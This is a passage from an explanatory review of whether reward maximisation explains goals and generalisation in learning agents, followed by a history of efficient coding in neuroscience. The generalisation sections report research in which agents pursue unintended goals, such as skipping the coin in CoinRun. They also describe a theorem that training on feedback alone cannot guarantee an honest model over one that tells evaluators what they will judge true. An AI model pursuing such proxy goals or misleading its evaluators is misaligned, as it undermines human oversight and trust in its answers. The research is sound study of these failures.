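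| Policy | Red light, red button | Red light, green button | Green light, red button | Green light, green button | I(S;A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match | ½ | 0 | 0 | ½ | 1 bit |
| Mismatch | 0 | ½ | ½ | 0 | 1 bit |
| Even mixture | ¼ | ¼ | ¼ | ¼ | 0 bits |

If each combination of state and action had a fixed reward or penalty, the mixture's expected penalty would be the average of the other two penalties, which is 1 bit. Its actual penalty is 0, so a penalty on I(S;A) is not the expectation of any fixed reward.

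It also breaks independence. An agent that cares only about simplicity finds matching and mismatching equally good. If each is mixed half and half with matching, the first is still matching, at 1 bit, and the second becomes an even mixture of matching and mismatching, at 0 bits. Independence implies that the two results should be equally good, but the agent prefers the even mixture.

This makes the penalty different from most costs of acting. The energy that an animal spends on turning its head is an ordinary negative reward, since a given turn costs the same whatever the animal does at other times. In Leibfried and Grau-Moya (2019), *Mutual-Information Regularization in Markov Decision Processes and Actor-Critic Learning*, the charge for taking action a in state s is proportional to

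log [π(a|s) / π(a)]

where π(a|s) is the probability of the action in that state and π(a) is its overall frequency. With logarithms to base 2, pressing red when the light is red costs 1 bit for an agent that always matches, because the probability is 1 and the overall frequency is one half. For an agent that presses at random, the same press under the same light costs nothing.

Memory helped with the two-state task, but it can't help on a single trial here because complexity is a property of the probabilities, not of any event in the trial. Over many trials, a designer could measure how closely the recorded presses followed the lights and penalise a close match. This reward would approximate the preference, but it wouldn't be Markov because it would depend on the whole record.

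A capacity limit can be a fact about the agent rather than part of its goal. An agent that can't carry more than half a bit of information from light to button has fewer policies to choose from, but an ordinary reward can still rank them. If a designer instead tells an agent with plenty of capacity to stay below half a bit, the limit becomes part of the goal and also breaks independence, because matching and mismatching both exceed the limit while their mixture does not. So the reward hypothesis is compatible with the mildest efficient-coding claim, but not with the claim that agents value simplicity for its own sake.

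### A game with a changing reward

Reinforcement learning may still work for a goal that has no fixed reward. *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* (Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues, 2021) describes a policy by its *occupancy* d(s,a), how often the agent takes each action in each state. The expected reward is the sum of r(s,a)d(s,a) over all states and actions, which is linear in d, so a mixture of policies always scores the average of its parts. The paper allows any penalty f(d) that is *convex*, meaning that a mixture's penalty is never higher than the average of its parts' penalties. The penalty in the example of the lights is convex, since it is 0 for the mixture and the average is 1. Several familiar goals can also be written as convex penalties, such as visiting all states as evenly as possible, imitating an expert, or maximising one reward while keeping another above a threshold.

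They prove that some convex goals have no equivalent fixed reward. Every fixed reward has at least one deterministic policy among its best, but for some convex goals, all the best policies are random. The lights are an example if matching adds 1 point and each bit subtracts half a point. Always matching the light and ignoring it both score 0.5, while matching it 80% of the time scores 0.66, the maximum.

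The way round this is to let the reward change. At any given occupancy, a convex cost can be approximated from below by a linear one, and a linear cost is just a fixed charge for each action in each state. The full cost is the highest of all these approximations:

f(d) = max over λ of [λ·d − f*(λ)]

Here λ is the list of charges, λ·d is the agent's total charge, and f* is a correction that depends only on λ. Minimising f(d) therefore becomes a game between two players. One sets the charges to make the corrected total as large as possible, and the other, an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm, looks for a policy that lowers it.

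In the lights example, if the agent starts by matching, the first player raises the penalty for matching. The agent switches to mismatching, and the first player shifts the penalties in response. Any single round may produce a poor policy, but the average over all rounds approaches the even mixture. Zahavy and colleagues prove that, for suitable algorithms and bounded penalties, the gap between this average and the best possible result shrinks at least as fast as 1/√K, where K is the number of rounds.

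The paper's title accurately describes the method, because the agent maximises a reward in every round. But the method doesn't show that the reward hypothesis holds for these goals, because the reward depends on how the agent has behaved so far, and the goal itself is defined by f, which isn't a reward.

### When the agent chooses what it sees

The lights come on equally often whatever the agent does. In most tasks, though, an agent's actions affect which states it meets, and I(S;A) may then fail to be convex. For example, an agent might spend its life either in a red room pressing a red button or in a green room pressing a green button. Each policy has a complexity of 0 bits, because the state never varies. If the agent flips a coin at the start to choose its room, the button identifies the room, so mixing the policies raises the complexity to 1 bit instead of reducing it as it did with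 the lights.

Tanaka, Sandberg and Skoglund (2017) explain in *Transfer-Entropy-Regularized Markov Decision Processes* that minimising an ordinary cost plus I(S;A) is a convex problem with a well-known solution when there is a single decision and the state frequencies are fixed, but is generally not convex when there is a sequence of decisions. Their algorithm for the sequential problem converges to a policy that satisfies the necessary conditions for being the best, but may not be the best. The game of Zahavy and colleagues also loses its guarantee when the cost isn't convex, and yields only upper and lower bounds on the best result.

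Leibfried and Grau-Moya find a related difficulty in calculating values. Standard methods update the value of one state at a time. But the penalty for an action depends on how often the agent takes it overall, and therefore on the policy in every other state, so the states can't be updated independently. In practice, they compute this overall frequency using a fixed distribution of states that doesn't depend on the policy. This makes each update solvable, but the standard proofs that the process converges still don't apply directly.

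The penalty in the usual objective for training language models is easier to handle. It measures how far the model has moved from a reference policy that stays fixed however the model behaves in other states, so the penalty can be calculated separately for each state. But it still isn't a fixed reward. If the reference policy presses each button half the time, matching and mismatching each get a penalty of 1 bit, and an even mixture of the two gets none, as before.

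### The challenge from evolution

In *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025), Mani Hamidi and Terrence Deacon ask whether the theorem covers the goals of living things. They accept the theorem but argue that organisms violate two of its conditions.

Hamidi and Deacon think completeness fails because evolution produces organisms that no single scale can rank. Grass and grasshoppers both persist, and neither is better. This seems true, but it's a fact about evolution rather than about any organism's goals. Natural selection doesn't involve a choice between grass and grasshoppers, and an individual grasshopper might still have complete preferences. To connect evolution to an organism's goals, Hamidi and Deacon appeal to theories in which patterns of neural activity compete and multiply within one brain. Those theories are still speculative, and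 even a brain that generates many incomparable options may rank the ones it has to choose between.

Hamidi and Deacon's argument about independence is better, because it concerns a single animal. An animal's temperature, water and salt have lethal limits, so they regard its drives as thresholds to satisfy rather than quantities to maximise. Suppose foraging carries a 2% risk of death each day, hiding carries none, and the animal has to keep its average risk at 1%. Its best policy is to forage half the time. A fixed reward can make foraging better, hiding better, or both equally good, but it can't make an even mixture better than both.

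Hamidi and Deacon concede that having many drives isn't enough for this argument, since a single reward can combine them and take hunger or thirst into account. The argument therefore depends on whether animals really keep their risk within a budget. An animal might instead weigh food against danger, accepting a little more risk for a lot more food, and a single reward could represent that. Hamidi and Deacon cite recordings in which individual dopamine neurons carry different error signals, but an animal could have many such signals in either case.

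### Expressing a goal and learning it

None of these theorems shows that an agent can learn to achieve the goals a reward can express. Abel and colleagues note that a reward is used both to define a task and to provide "bread crumbs" that help the agent learn it, but they explicitly set learning aside and study only the first use. The pebble collector's reward, for example, defines the task but doesn't guide the agent to the first pebble.

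Rewards that express the same goal can also differ greatly in how much they help the agent. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, give the example of a runner who wants to finish the Boston marathon in under four hours and stays motivated by trying to beat the previous day's time. A bonus for each improvement gives the runner something to work for every day. On its own, however, the bonus changes the goal, because the best plan is now to slip back and improve repeatedly. If the runner also loses points for slipping back, in the right proportion, the bonuses and losses cancel out and preserve the original goal.

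Agents can learn some goals that a single reward cannot express. Skalse and Abate list existing algorithms for strict priorities, constraints, risk aversion and some goals about what the agent could do. These algorithms keep several rewards separate or use more than the expected return.

Abel and Ho treat expressive power as only one property of a goal representation, alongside how efficiently an agent can learn with it and how well the agent generalises. For example, an agent can predict the whole range of returns that might follow an action instead of just the average. If it still chooses the action with the highest average, its goal is unchanged, but the richer predictions can help it generalise.

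## Does maximising reward explain generalisation?

A reward can express a designer's goal perfectly and still leave open how an agent will behave in new situations, because training rewards the agent only in the situations it meets. Suppose an agent has two buttons and learns that pressing the left one when a red light comes on earns a point. It has never seen a green or a blue light. Four deterministic policies press left for red, and they differ only in how they respond to the new colours: left for both, right for both, left for green and right for blue, or the reverse. All four earn the maximum reward in training, so saying that the agent maximises reward can't explain why it ends up with one of them rather than another.

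This is the underdetermination argument. The number of tied policies grows quickly, and four actions and twenty unseen situations give more than a trillion. Silver and colleagues point out that an agent that generalises badly will lose reward later. But when the green light first comes on, the agent has to press a button before reward has favoured either one.

### Training levels and test levels

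An agent tested on the same few levels it trained on can score well by memorising them. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) therefore introduced CoinRun, a simple platform game in which a computer generates each level from a number. Researchers can train an agent on some levels and test it on others without running out of new ones. The character starts at the far left and has to get past obstacles that kill it on contact to reach a coin at the far right, which is the only source of reward.

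With enough levels and enough training, agents become nearly optimal on every CoinRun level, including new ones. But agents trained on only a few levels can do very badly on unfamiliar levels. In *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, Ghosh and colleagues (2021) used PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, to train agents on 50 levels of a maze game. The game comes from Procgen, a collection whose levels are generated in the same way as CoinRun's. By the end of training, the agents did worse on new mazes than a policy that moves at random.

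In both cases, the agents were trained to maximise expected return on their training levels. Whether they generalised depended on other factors, such as the number of those levels.

### The coin at the end of the level

Training on many levels isn't enough by itself to make an agent generalise as intended. In CoinRun, the coin is always at the right-hand end, so an agent that goes for the coin and an agent that just goes right earn the same reward. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 100,000 of these levels for 200 million time steps, with a reward of 10 for the coin. They then put the coin in random places that the agent could reach. The agents still dodged the obstacles skilfully, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

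Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralisation*, meaning that the agent keeps its abilities in a new environment but appears to pursue the wrong goal. It differs from an ordinary failure of ability, in which the agent dies or gets stuck, and from a badly chosen reward, since the reward here was exactly what the designers wanted.

An agent's score can look like partial success and so hide the problem. *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023) repeats the experiment with a trained agent that got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels. A baseline agent got it in 55.50%, because the coin is often on the way. The small difference may reflect only the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

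Langosco and colleagues also studied the two parts of their agent that PPO trains, an actor that chooses the moves and a critic that predicts future reward. Across 950 images from the game, the critic's predictions were much higher at the end of the level, and the presence of the coin made no discernible difference. When they made the end wall permeable, the critic's prediction was highest just before the wall, but the actor went through it and kept going right in all 114 cases. The critic and actor had therefore learned different goals from the same reward, reaching the wall and moving right, instead of getting the coin.

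In another test, agents learned to find a yellow line in a maze and then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. They chose the gem 89% of the time, although training had never rewarded them for choosing colour over shape. In a third test, agents earned reward for opening chests, each of which used up a key. There were twice as many chests as keys in training, so it made sense to collect every key. When Langosco and colleagues reversed the proportions, the agents still went out of their way to collect keys they didn't need. Some even tried to reach the pictures of keys in the on-screen inventory.

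As the bottle cap shows, any behaviour maximises some reward, so it is unclear what it means for an agent to pursue "the wrong goal". Langosco and colleagues address this by comparing two explanations of an agent's path. They calculate how likely the path would be if the agent were pursuing one of a fixed list of goals, and how likely it would be if the agent were following an arbitrary rule. On simulated paths in a grid, this method gave a probability of 0.9999 that a policy heading for the goal's old position was goal-directed, and 0.07 for a policy that had memorised one route and otherwise moved at random. The method gives "the wrong goal" a definite meaning, although the calculation is impractical in large environments.

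When just 2% of the training levels in CoinRun had randomly placed coins, the agents became much better at pursuing the coin. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, found that placing coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level was enough for an agent to find them anywhere in the level. These changes left the reward function the same, so the reward was adequate and the fault lay in the choice of levels. This weakens the conclusion in *Agent-centric learning* that relying on external reward fails to produce representations that generalise.

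### Reward over a distribution of tasks

A defender of reward maximisation can therefore say that the objective was never the reward on one particular batch of levels. It is the expected return over a whole distribution Λ of levels,

V(π; Λ) = E[V(π; θ)], with each level θ drawn from Λ

If Λ includes levels with the coin in the middle, an agent that always goes right is no longer optimal. Optimality across Λ is a good definition of generalising well, and it distinguishes between the two goals.

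In practice, though, training only comes close to the maximum. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) prove that a policy can come this close while pursuing the wrong goal. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and training gets within ε of the best possible average. If the two goals call for different behaviour in no more than a fraction ε of training levels, a policy that pursues the wrong goal everywhere can still be within ε of the best average. For example, when the coin is in the middle in only 1% of levels, ignoring it lowers the average return by at most 0.01.

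Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained a simulated mouse to find cheese in a maze. When the cheese was usually in the corner, the mouse learned to go to the corner instead of to the cheese, unless the cheese was elsewhere in about 10% of the training levels. When the cheese was usually on a dish, the mouse learned to ignore the dish if the cheese was off it in 1% of levels. Some wrong goals are evidently easier to learn than others, and the definition of expected return doesn't explain why.

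They propose training on *regret*, which is how far a policy falls short of the best possible return on a level:

G(π; θ) = max V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ)

The maximum is over all policies π′. A mouse that always goes to the corner has low average regret if the cheese is nearly always there, but high regret on the few levels where it isn't. The proposal is to minimise regret on the worst distribution of levels. A policy within ε of the best by this standard is within ε of the maximum expected return on every distribution of those levels, however rare the informative levels were in training.

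To approximate this, a second program keeps choosing levels on which the agent's regret is high. The most advanced version that Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried still performed well when only one level in 100,000 was informative, provided it was given the maximum return for each level. When it had to estimate the maximum from the agent's past results, it did worse than ordinary training in the game of keys and chests.

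Regret is still defined by reward, so these results are the best evidence here that a reward-based objective can improve generalisation. But the guarantee covers only the levels the designers include, and it requires a correct reward on each. If every available level has the cheese in the corner, neither average return nor regret can distinguish an agent that seeks the cheese from one that goes to the corner. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) extends the approach from levels to objectives, suggesting that developers also test a system on requirements they held back from training.

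Sometimes developers can't include the informative cases in training. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, imagine an AI that answers questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rainfall and wind. Its developers have no measurements of sunshine, so the reward can't depend directly on whether the sun was shining. One agent might answer with its honest best guess, and another with whatever the evaluators would judge to be true. As long as the evaluators judge correctly, both agents earn the same reward. Friedl and colleagues prove that no training method based only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce the honest agent, even if all the feedback is correct. Their theorem doesn't show that training is more likely to produce the dishonest one.

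### Uncertainty about the task

Ghosh and colleagues make a more ambitious case for treating generalisation as a reward problem. They argue that an agent in a new environment is uncertain which task it faces, and that it must take this uncertainty into account to behave well.

In a simple example, each building has food behind one of four identical doors. In a building it knows, the agent earns the most reward by going straight to the right door, so it never needs to remember which doors it has tried. In a new building, a policy that always responds to the same view in the same way keeps trying the same door, and three times out of four it never finds the food. Choosing at random finds the food in four attempts on average, and remembering the failed doors reduces this to two and a half. So a policy that is perfect in training can do worse than a random one in testing, as the agents in the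 50-level maze experiment did.

A problem is *partially observable* when the agent can't see everything that matters. The new building is partially observable even if the agent can see every wall and door, because it can't see which of the possible buildings it is in. Reinforcement learning already has a theory of such problems. The agent should choose the policy that maximises

E[V_M(π)], with M drawn from P(M | D)

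where M is a possible task, D is the agent's training experience, and P(M | D) is the probability of each task given that experience. Ghosh and colleagues prove that this quantity equals the expected return in testing, as long as the *prior*, the probabilities assigned to tasks before training, is correct. On this account, exploring and remembering failures are simply ways of maximising reward under uncertainty. Ghosh and colleagues add that better representations can't fully solve the problem, since the training experience would still leave some uncertainty.

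The difficulty is where the prior comes from. In the coloured-lights example, suppose each new colour has one correct button, worth a point. The table compares the four policies under two priors. The first makes all four combinations of correct buttons equally likely. The second gives a 70% chance that left is correct for every colour and divides the remaining 30% equally among all four combinations.

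| Response to green, blue | Training reward per trial | Expected new points, all combinations equally likely | Expected new points, left probably correct throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, left | 1 | 1 | 1.7 |
| Left, right | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Right, left | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Right, right | 1 | 1 | 0.3 |

With equal probabilities, the tie remains. With the other probabilities, pressing left for everything is clearly best, but only because the prior already favoured a rule that covers all the colours. Reward maximisation can turn a prior into a policy, but it doesn't supply the prior. (A later section asks whether a preference for compact representations would be a good one.)

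### What the learning procedure contributes

Real agents rarely calculate such probabilities. But a neural network tends to reach some of the tied solutions rather than others when it is trained by *gradient descent*, which repeatedly adjusts the network's parameters in the direction that most improves its score. This tendency is called *implicit bias* because the objective doesn't specify it.

Razin, Alexander and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit Bias of Policy Gradient in Linear Quadratic Control*, study a case simple enough to calculate. A controller has to bring a system, described by D numbers, to zero and keep it there for H steps. The system changes according to

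next state = (A + BK) × current state

where A describes how the system moves by itself, B describes the effect of the controls, and K is the controller. Training starts the system from only a few states. A controller is perfect in training if it sends each of these to zero in one step. Infinitely many controllers do so, because K can take any value in directions that the starting states don't cover.

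Learning begins with K = 0, and each update changes K only in the directions of states that the system has just passed through. If the system never leaves the directions it started in, the finished controller does nothing at all for other starting states. But if the system, left alone, moves through every direction in turn, an untrained controller lets it drift into new states, and the updates improve K there too. For one system of this kind, Razin and colleagues prove that the error on new starting states is at most

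4(D − 1)² / (H + D)²

of what it would be for a controller that ignores those states. With five dimensions and five steps, the limit is 64%. With 45 steps, it is under 3%.

The finished controller never visits those extra states in training, because it reaches zero in one step. It can handle them only because earlier versions made mistakes, and those mistakes don't affect its final score. Of all the controllers that are perfect in training, the one with the smallest parameters, measured by the sum of their squares, doesn't generalise at all, so learning didn't simply find the smallest solution. Razin and colleagues observed similar generalisation in experiments with neural networks and more complicated systems.

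Implicit bias can also make a bad solution win. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, analyse an agent that follows one of several fixed policies, with probabilities that training adjusts. Policy i has probability wᵢ and average reward rᵢ, and the overall average is r̄. Training raises the policy's score, which determines its probability, at the rate

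wᵢ(rᵢ − r̄)

If two policies tie for the highest reward, training on reward widens the lead of the one that started with the higher probability. That policy gains probability faster as long as some worse policy remains.

They then trained a small language model to fail in this way. They first taught it to respond as one of two characters. "Alice" answered multiple-choice questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, while "Bob" did the opposite. They then used reinforcement learning on questions labelled A, rewarding only correct answers. Accuracy on these rose from 0.40 to 0.63, but accuracy on the same questions labelled B fell from 0.40 to zero, because the model now always responded as Alice. A policy that answered under both labels would have earned just as much reward, but the earlier training had made it very unlikely. The setup is artificial, so the experiment shows that such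 a failure is possible, but not how common it is.

Implicit bias therefore explains a good deal, but it moves the explanation from the objective to the learning procedure. The explanation can also be empty if researchers identify the bias only after seeing the result. Langosco and colleagues' agents preferred the right colour to the right shape, but *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026), which also used PPO and a similar network, found that shape usually mattered more than colour.

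Brown and Young do try to predict such preferences. They trained 108 agents, in one or two stages, to find objects of particular shapes and colours in mazes, then offered them 276 pairs of objects. The reward had never required a choice between two objects, but the agents' preferences were fairly consistent. A single score per object for each agent correctly predicted which of two objects the agent would reach more often in about 90% of the pairs held back for testing. Brown and Young also built a model that describes each agent by ten values, which it calculates by simulating the agent's training rather than by fitting them to the agent's choices. The model uses the same 57 settings for every agent. When these settings were fitted only to agents trained in one stage, the model also predicted the preferences of agents trained in two.

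The agents were small, and Brown and Young trained each only once. Even so, an agent that had learned to find one object and then another still valued features of the first, although those features no longer brought it any reward. Two agents can therefore finish training on the same reward but go to different objects in a new maze because of what they learned earlier.

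## What is efficient coding, and how did it reach the study of decisions?

A learner that can't keep everything it observes must choose which features to keep, and the rewards in training often don't determine which ones. Efficient coding is a way to choose them from the statistics of the observations alone. It began in the 1950s as a theory of the senses, soon after Claude Shannon founded information theory, and at first it had little to do with reward.

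### Predictable pictures and cheap messages

Attneave (1954), in *Some Informational Aspects of Visual Perception*, used a guessing game to show how predictable a picture can be. The picture showed a black ink bottle on a brown desk against a white wall, and was divided into 4,000 cells. Players went through the cells row by row, guessing each one's colour until they got it right. Random guessing would produce about 4,000 errors, but the six players made between 13 and 26. Attneave estimated that the picture contained at most 156 bits of information, whereas 4,000 unrelated cells would contain 6,340. At least 97.5% of the picture was therefore *redundant*, meaning that a viewer could predict it from the rest.

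Most of the errors came at edges, especially where an edge changed direction. Attneave drew a recognisable sleeping cat by marking the 38 points where its outline curved most and joining them with straight lines. On this view, a major function of perception is to describe a scene economically.

The physiologist Horace Barlow turned the idea into a hypothesis about nerves. Barlow (1961), in *Possible Principles Underlying the Transformations of Sensory Messages*, proposed that the relays between the sense organs and the brain recode messages to reduce their redundancy while losing little information. Barlow defined redundancy as the share of a channel's capacity that goes unused:

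redundancy = 1 − I/C

Here I is the information the channel carries and C is the most it could carry. Suppose two nerve fibres enter a relay. Both fire 70% of the time, only the first fires 15% of the time, neither fires 10% of the time, and only the second fires 5% of the time. Copying these messages takes 1.6 impulses on average. Barlow's relay uses the fewest impulses for the most common message, so it sends none when both fibres fire and two when only the second does. This reduces the average to 0.35 impulses without losing information, because each input still has its own output.

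Barlow's paper also described a rival, the "password" hypothesis, in which the senses pick out the few stimuli that call for a particular response. A frog snaps at small moving objects and dives away from large ones overhead, and its eye seems well suited to detecting both. In this hypothesis, what the senses keep depends on what the animal does, whereas in the redundancy hypothesis it depends only on how often each message occurs. Barlow thought that both could be true, and he gave reward a role in the redundancy hypothesis too. A rat that runs a maze once a day should look for the clue to the right turning among patterns that also occur about once a day. A code that sorts messages by frequency makes that search easier, but the rat still needs reward to learn from.

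### The blowfly's eye and sparse codes

In 1981, Simon Laughlin compared the theory with recordings from the large monopolar cells in a blowfly's eye. These cells respond to contrast, and their range of responses is limited. *Principles of perceptual representation*, a textbook chapter, explains what the theory predicts. A cell with four distinguishable response levels can carry at most 2 bits, and only if it uses all four equally often. If it simply divided the range of contrasts into four equal intervals, it might use the levels 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time and carry only 1.47 bits. It does better to give its lowest response to the lowest quarter of the contrasts it meets, its next response to the next quarter, and so on. With many levels, the response to a contrast s should match the *cumulative distribution*, the proportion of contrasts that are no higher than s:

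response(s) ∝ P(contrast ≤ s)

Laughlin measured the contrasts in the fly's natural surroundings and found that the cells' responses closely followed the predicted curve. The match was impressive because the prediction was based only on the measured contrasts, with no parameters to adjust.

Bruno Olshausen and David Field extended this kind of reasoning to whole images in 1996. They treated each image as a sum of features, then searched for the features and activities that minimised

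(error in reconstructing the image)² + λ Σ|v|

where v is the activity of each feature and λ sets the penalty on activity. The penalty makes the code *sparse*, so that only a few features are active at once. The features that emerged were short edges at particular orientations, much like those that "simple" cells in the primary visual cortex respond to. The chapter cites a study of that region in which an average of only 2.5% of neurons responded to each natural image. Sparse activity also saves energy. One estimate from the brain's use of glucose is that cortical neurons can afford less than one impulse per second on average.

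### Information and redundancy

Maximising information and removing redundancy can favour different codes. Suppose one code carries 1 bit through a channel with a capacity of 1 bit, and another carries 1.8 bits through a channel with a capacity of 2. The second code carries more information, even though it has 10% redundancy and the first has none. Park and Pillow (2026) point out in *Bayesian efficient coding* that a code can reduce Barlow's measure of redundancy either by carrying more information or by using a smaller channel.

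If the capacity is fixed, the two aims are the same. If there is also no noise, both require the responses to be as varied as possible. Each neuron should then use its full range, as in the blowfly, and neurons shouldn't duplicate one another.

When there is noise, however, duplication can protect a message, as it did when Glukhov's signal was sent several times. Neighbouring points in a natural scene usually have similar brightness. In good light, cells in the retina can subtract the brightness predicted from neighbouring points and send only the difference. In dim light, much of that difference is noise, so the cells convey more information by averaging over neighbouring points, even though their outputs then partly duplicate each other. Atick and Redlich showed that maximising information predicts this shift from subtracting to averaging, which matches measurements of the retina.

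In *Redundancy reduction revisited*, Barlow (2001) concluded that the original hypothesis had put too much weight on compression. The two human optic nerves contain about two million fibres, but the primary visual cortex alone has about a billion neurons. The cortex can't create information about the scene, so if its capacity is greater than that of the optic nerves, redundancy must increase.

Barlow's other reason concerned learning. To learn that a situation predicts reward, an animal needs to know how often the situation occurs. Ten on-off neurons can give each of 1,024 situations its own label, but a typical neuron is then active in about half of them, so its activity doesn't give a count for any one. In a simple model, reliable counts require about as many neurons as there are situations. Barlow came to think that the best code "depends enormously on the use" the brain will make of it.

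### Which bits are worth having?

The task with eight stimuli and two buttons shows why it matters what information is used for. The eight stimuli are equally likely, so there is no redundancy to remove. An agent with room for only one bit can divide them into two groups of four in 35 ways. Each division gives it exactly 1 bit, so it can't choose between them by counting bits. Only one division matches the buttons and earns a point on every trial. Another 18 put two stimuli for each button in each group, and these do no better than guessing.

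Bialek, de Ruyter van Steveninck and Tishby found good evidence for efficient coding in H1, a fly neuron that responds to horizontal motion. When the range of speeds changes, H1 rescales its responses by the factor that maximises information. But in *Efficient representation as a design principle for neural coding and computation* (2007), they also raise a problem. Shannon deliberately left meaning out of information theory, yet some bits are surely more valuable to an organism than others. They also find it hard to imagine that evolution could select for a number of bits as such.

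Their answer relies on the fact that acting takes time. An animal builds its representation from what it has already sensed, but the success of its action depends on what the world is like afterwards. Only information about the future can help, so the representation Z should maximise

I(Z; future) − λI(Z; past)

where λ is the penalty for each bit kept about the past. (This is a case of the *information bottleneck*, a general method of compressing one variable while keeping what it reveals about another.)

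An animal needs some minimum number of bits about the future to reach a given level of fitness, and its energy and tissue limit how many bits it can gather about the past. Bialek and colleagues conjecture that, under reasonable conditions, an organism that gets the most fitness from its resources also gets the most information about the future from what it keeps about the past.

Some evidence suggests that neurons are good at prediction. *Principles of perceptual representation* describes recordings by Palmer and colleagues from groups of retinal cells as a bar moved across the field of view. The cells' activity revealed almost as much about the bar's future as it could have, given how much it revealed about the bar's past.

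But some bits about the future are worthless too. A fly might be able to predict both the swaying of a leaf and the approach of a bird, and the formula values each prediction only by its number of bits. Bialek and colleagues' answer excludes information that comes too late to use, but it doesn't rank the rest by how useful it is to the fly.

It also conflicts with some earlier versions of efficient coding. A retinal cell that subtracts what its neighbours predict sends only what they failed to predict, while the new formula keeps whatever helps with prediction. The textbook chapter suggests that the two can be partly reconciled if the brain stores the predictable part in the connections between neurons instead of in their impulses.

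### The cost of a mistake

Park and Pillow deal with the value of information directly. Their theory, Bayesian efficient coding, has four ingredients:

- The *prior* is how often each stimulus occurs.
- The *encoding model* gives the probability of each neural response to each stimulus.
- The *capacity constraint* limits a resource, such as the average number of impulses.
- The *loss* measures how bad it is to be left with a particular state of uncertainty.

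After a response y, an ideal observer can work out the *posterior* P(x|y), the probability of each stimulus x given that response. The best code minimises the expected loss,

E[L(P(x|y))]

without exceeding the capacity. If the loss is the entropy of the posterior, the best code is the one that maximises mutual information. The classical theory is therefore a special case.

Park and Pillow compare two students taking a multiple-choice exam with four options per question. The first can always rule out two options but has no idea which of the other two is right. The second picks the right answer 80% of the time, and when that pick is wrong, the other three options are equally likely to be right. The first student has slightly more information, 1 bit per question compared with 0.96, but can expect a score of only 50%, compared with 80% for the second.

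In another of their examples, two unknown quantities each have a standard deviation of 10 before the neurons respond, and three codes reduce this uncertainty in different ways.

| Standard deviations that remain | Product | Sum | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 10 | 10 | 11 | 101 |
| 2 and 7 | 14 | 9 | 53 |
| 5 and 5 | 25 | 10 | 50 |

Entropy depends on the product, so the first code is the most informative, although it carries no information about the second quantity. The second code has the smallest sum. The third is best if the loss is the sum of squares, which penalises large errors heavily.

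The choice of loss makes the best code depend on the organism's goals, because the loss reflects what the organism stands to lose from each kind of mistake. If mistakes reduce reward, the best code depends on how the task gives out reward. The textbook chapter describes an analysis by Prat-Carrabin and Woodford, who measure a code's precision by its Fisher information, which reflects how sharply the responses change with the stimulus. When people have to tell stimuli apart and every right answer earns the same reward, the code that maximises reward and the code that maximises information both give a stimulus 16 times the precision if it is four times as common. A code that minimises squared error would give the more common stimulus only about 2.5 times the precision. A neuron that appears to maximise information may therefore be serving a task with a particular pattern of rewards.

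The blowfly may be an example. Park and Pillow reanalysed Laughlin's data with losses of the form

|error|ᵖ

When p is 2, this is the squared error. As p approaches 0, the size of an error matters less and less, and the best code approaches the one that maximises information. The best fit was at p = ½, where the typical gap between predicted and measured responses was 0.015, compared with 0.051 for maximising information. The cells appear to use their middle responses more often than their extreme ones. Schaffner and colleagues, whose work Park and Pillow discuss, arrived at the same code by maximising expected reward. They considered repeated choices between two stimuli, with rewards proportional to the stimulus, so confusing two similar stimuli loses little reward.

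This result is striking because Laughlin's study is perhaps the best-known evidence for maximising information. But the comparison uses ten data points from one type of cell, and Park and Pillow chose p to fit them, while Laughlin's prediction had no adjustable parameters. When they analysed H1, the best value of p was 5.75 under one assumption about the prior and 8.5 under another. They acknowledge that different combinations of loss and constraint can explain the same code. As with the bottle cap, an objective that researchers choose after seeing the behaviour explains little. The theory becomes easier to test if they first measure how much different mistakes harm the animal.

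### Learning to see before learning a task

A code that isn't tailored to a particular purpose could still be useful if the same features serve many purposes. *Efficient coding along the visual hierarchy* (Passi, Robinson and Bonner, 2026) tested this with an 11-layer artificial network. Each layer applies fixed filters, most of which detect edges, and then keeps the combinations of their outputs that vary most across natural images. The network learns these combinations one layer at a time, without labels or rewards.

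After 10,000 images, units in the later layers responded to textures, shapes and objects. To find out whether people could recognise these features, Passi and colleagues showed them a group of images that had produced either very high or very low activity in one unit. People then chose which of two other groups matched the first. They were right 87% of the time, compared with 68% for units from an untrained network with the same structure and 96% for units from a network trained on a million labelled images. When only the last layer had learned from the images, accuracy was 60%, so the earlier layers had to learn too.

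Passi and colleagues then used the networks to predict brain activity in eight people looking at photographs. With only 1,000 training images, a network that learned first from image statistics and then from labels predicted activity in the higher visual areas better than one trained on labels alone. With 10,000 images, the two did about equally well. Networks that learned from image statistics first also learned new categories more easily, especially when there were few categories and few examples.

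This is good evidence that compression can provide a useful starting point when labels are scarce. It doesn't show that a purely informational goal is enough, since Passi and colleagues state that the network still needs labels to classify images well. The designers also supplied the edge filters, and the learning rule favours whatever varies most, which helps only if the task depends on it.

### From sights to choices

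Montague and King-Casas (2007), in *Efficient statistics, common currencies and the problem of reward-harvesting*, proposed applying Barlow's approach to decisions. If vision fits the statistics of natural scenes, the way an animal represents its options might fit the statistics of natural rewards, such as where food tends to be and how often prey runs away. They use "efficiency" to mean getting the greatest return for the least energy.

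They saw two complications that don't arise in vision. Finding out what rewards are available takes effort, and the value of a reward depends on the animal's needs. A researcher can point a camera at a landscape to collect its statistics, but nobody knows how to make a similar record of an animal's internal state.

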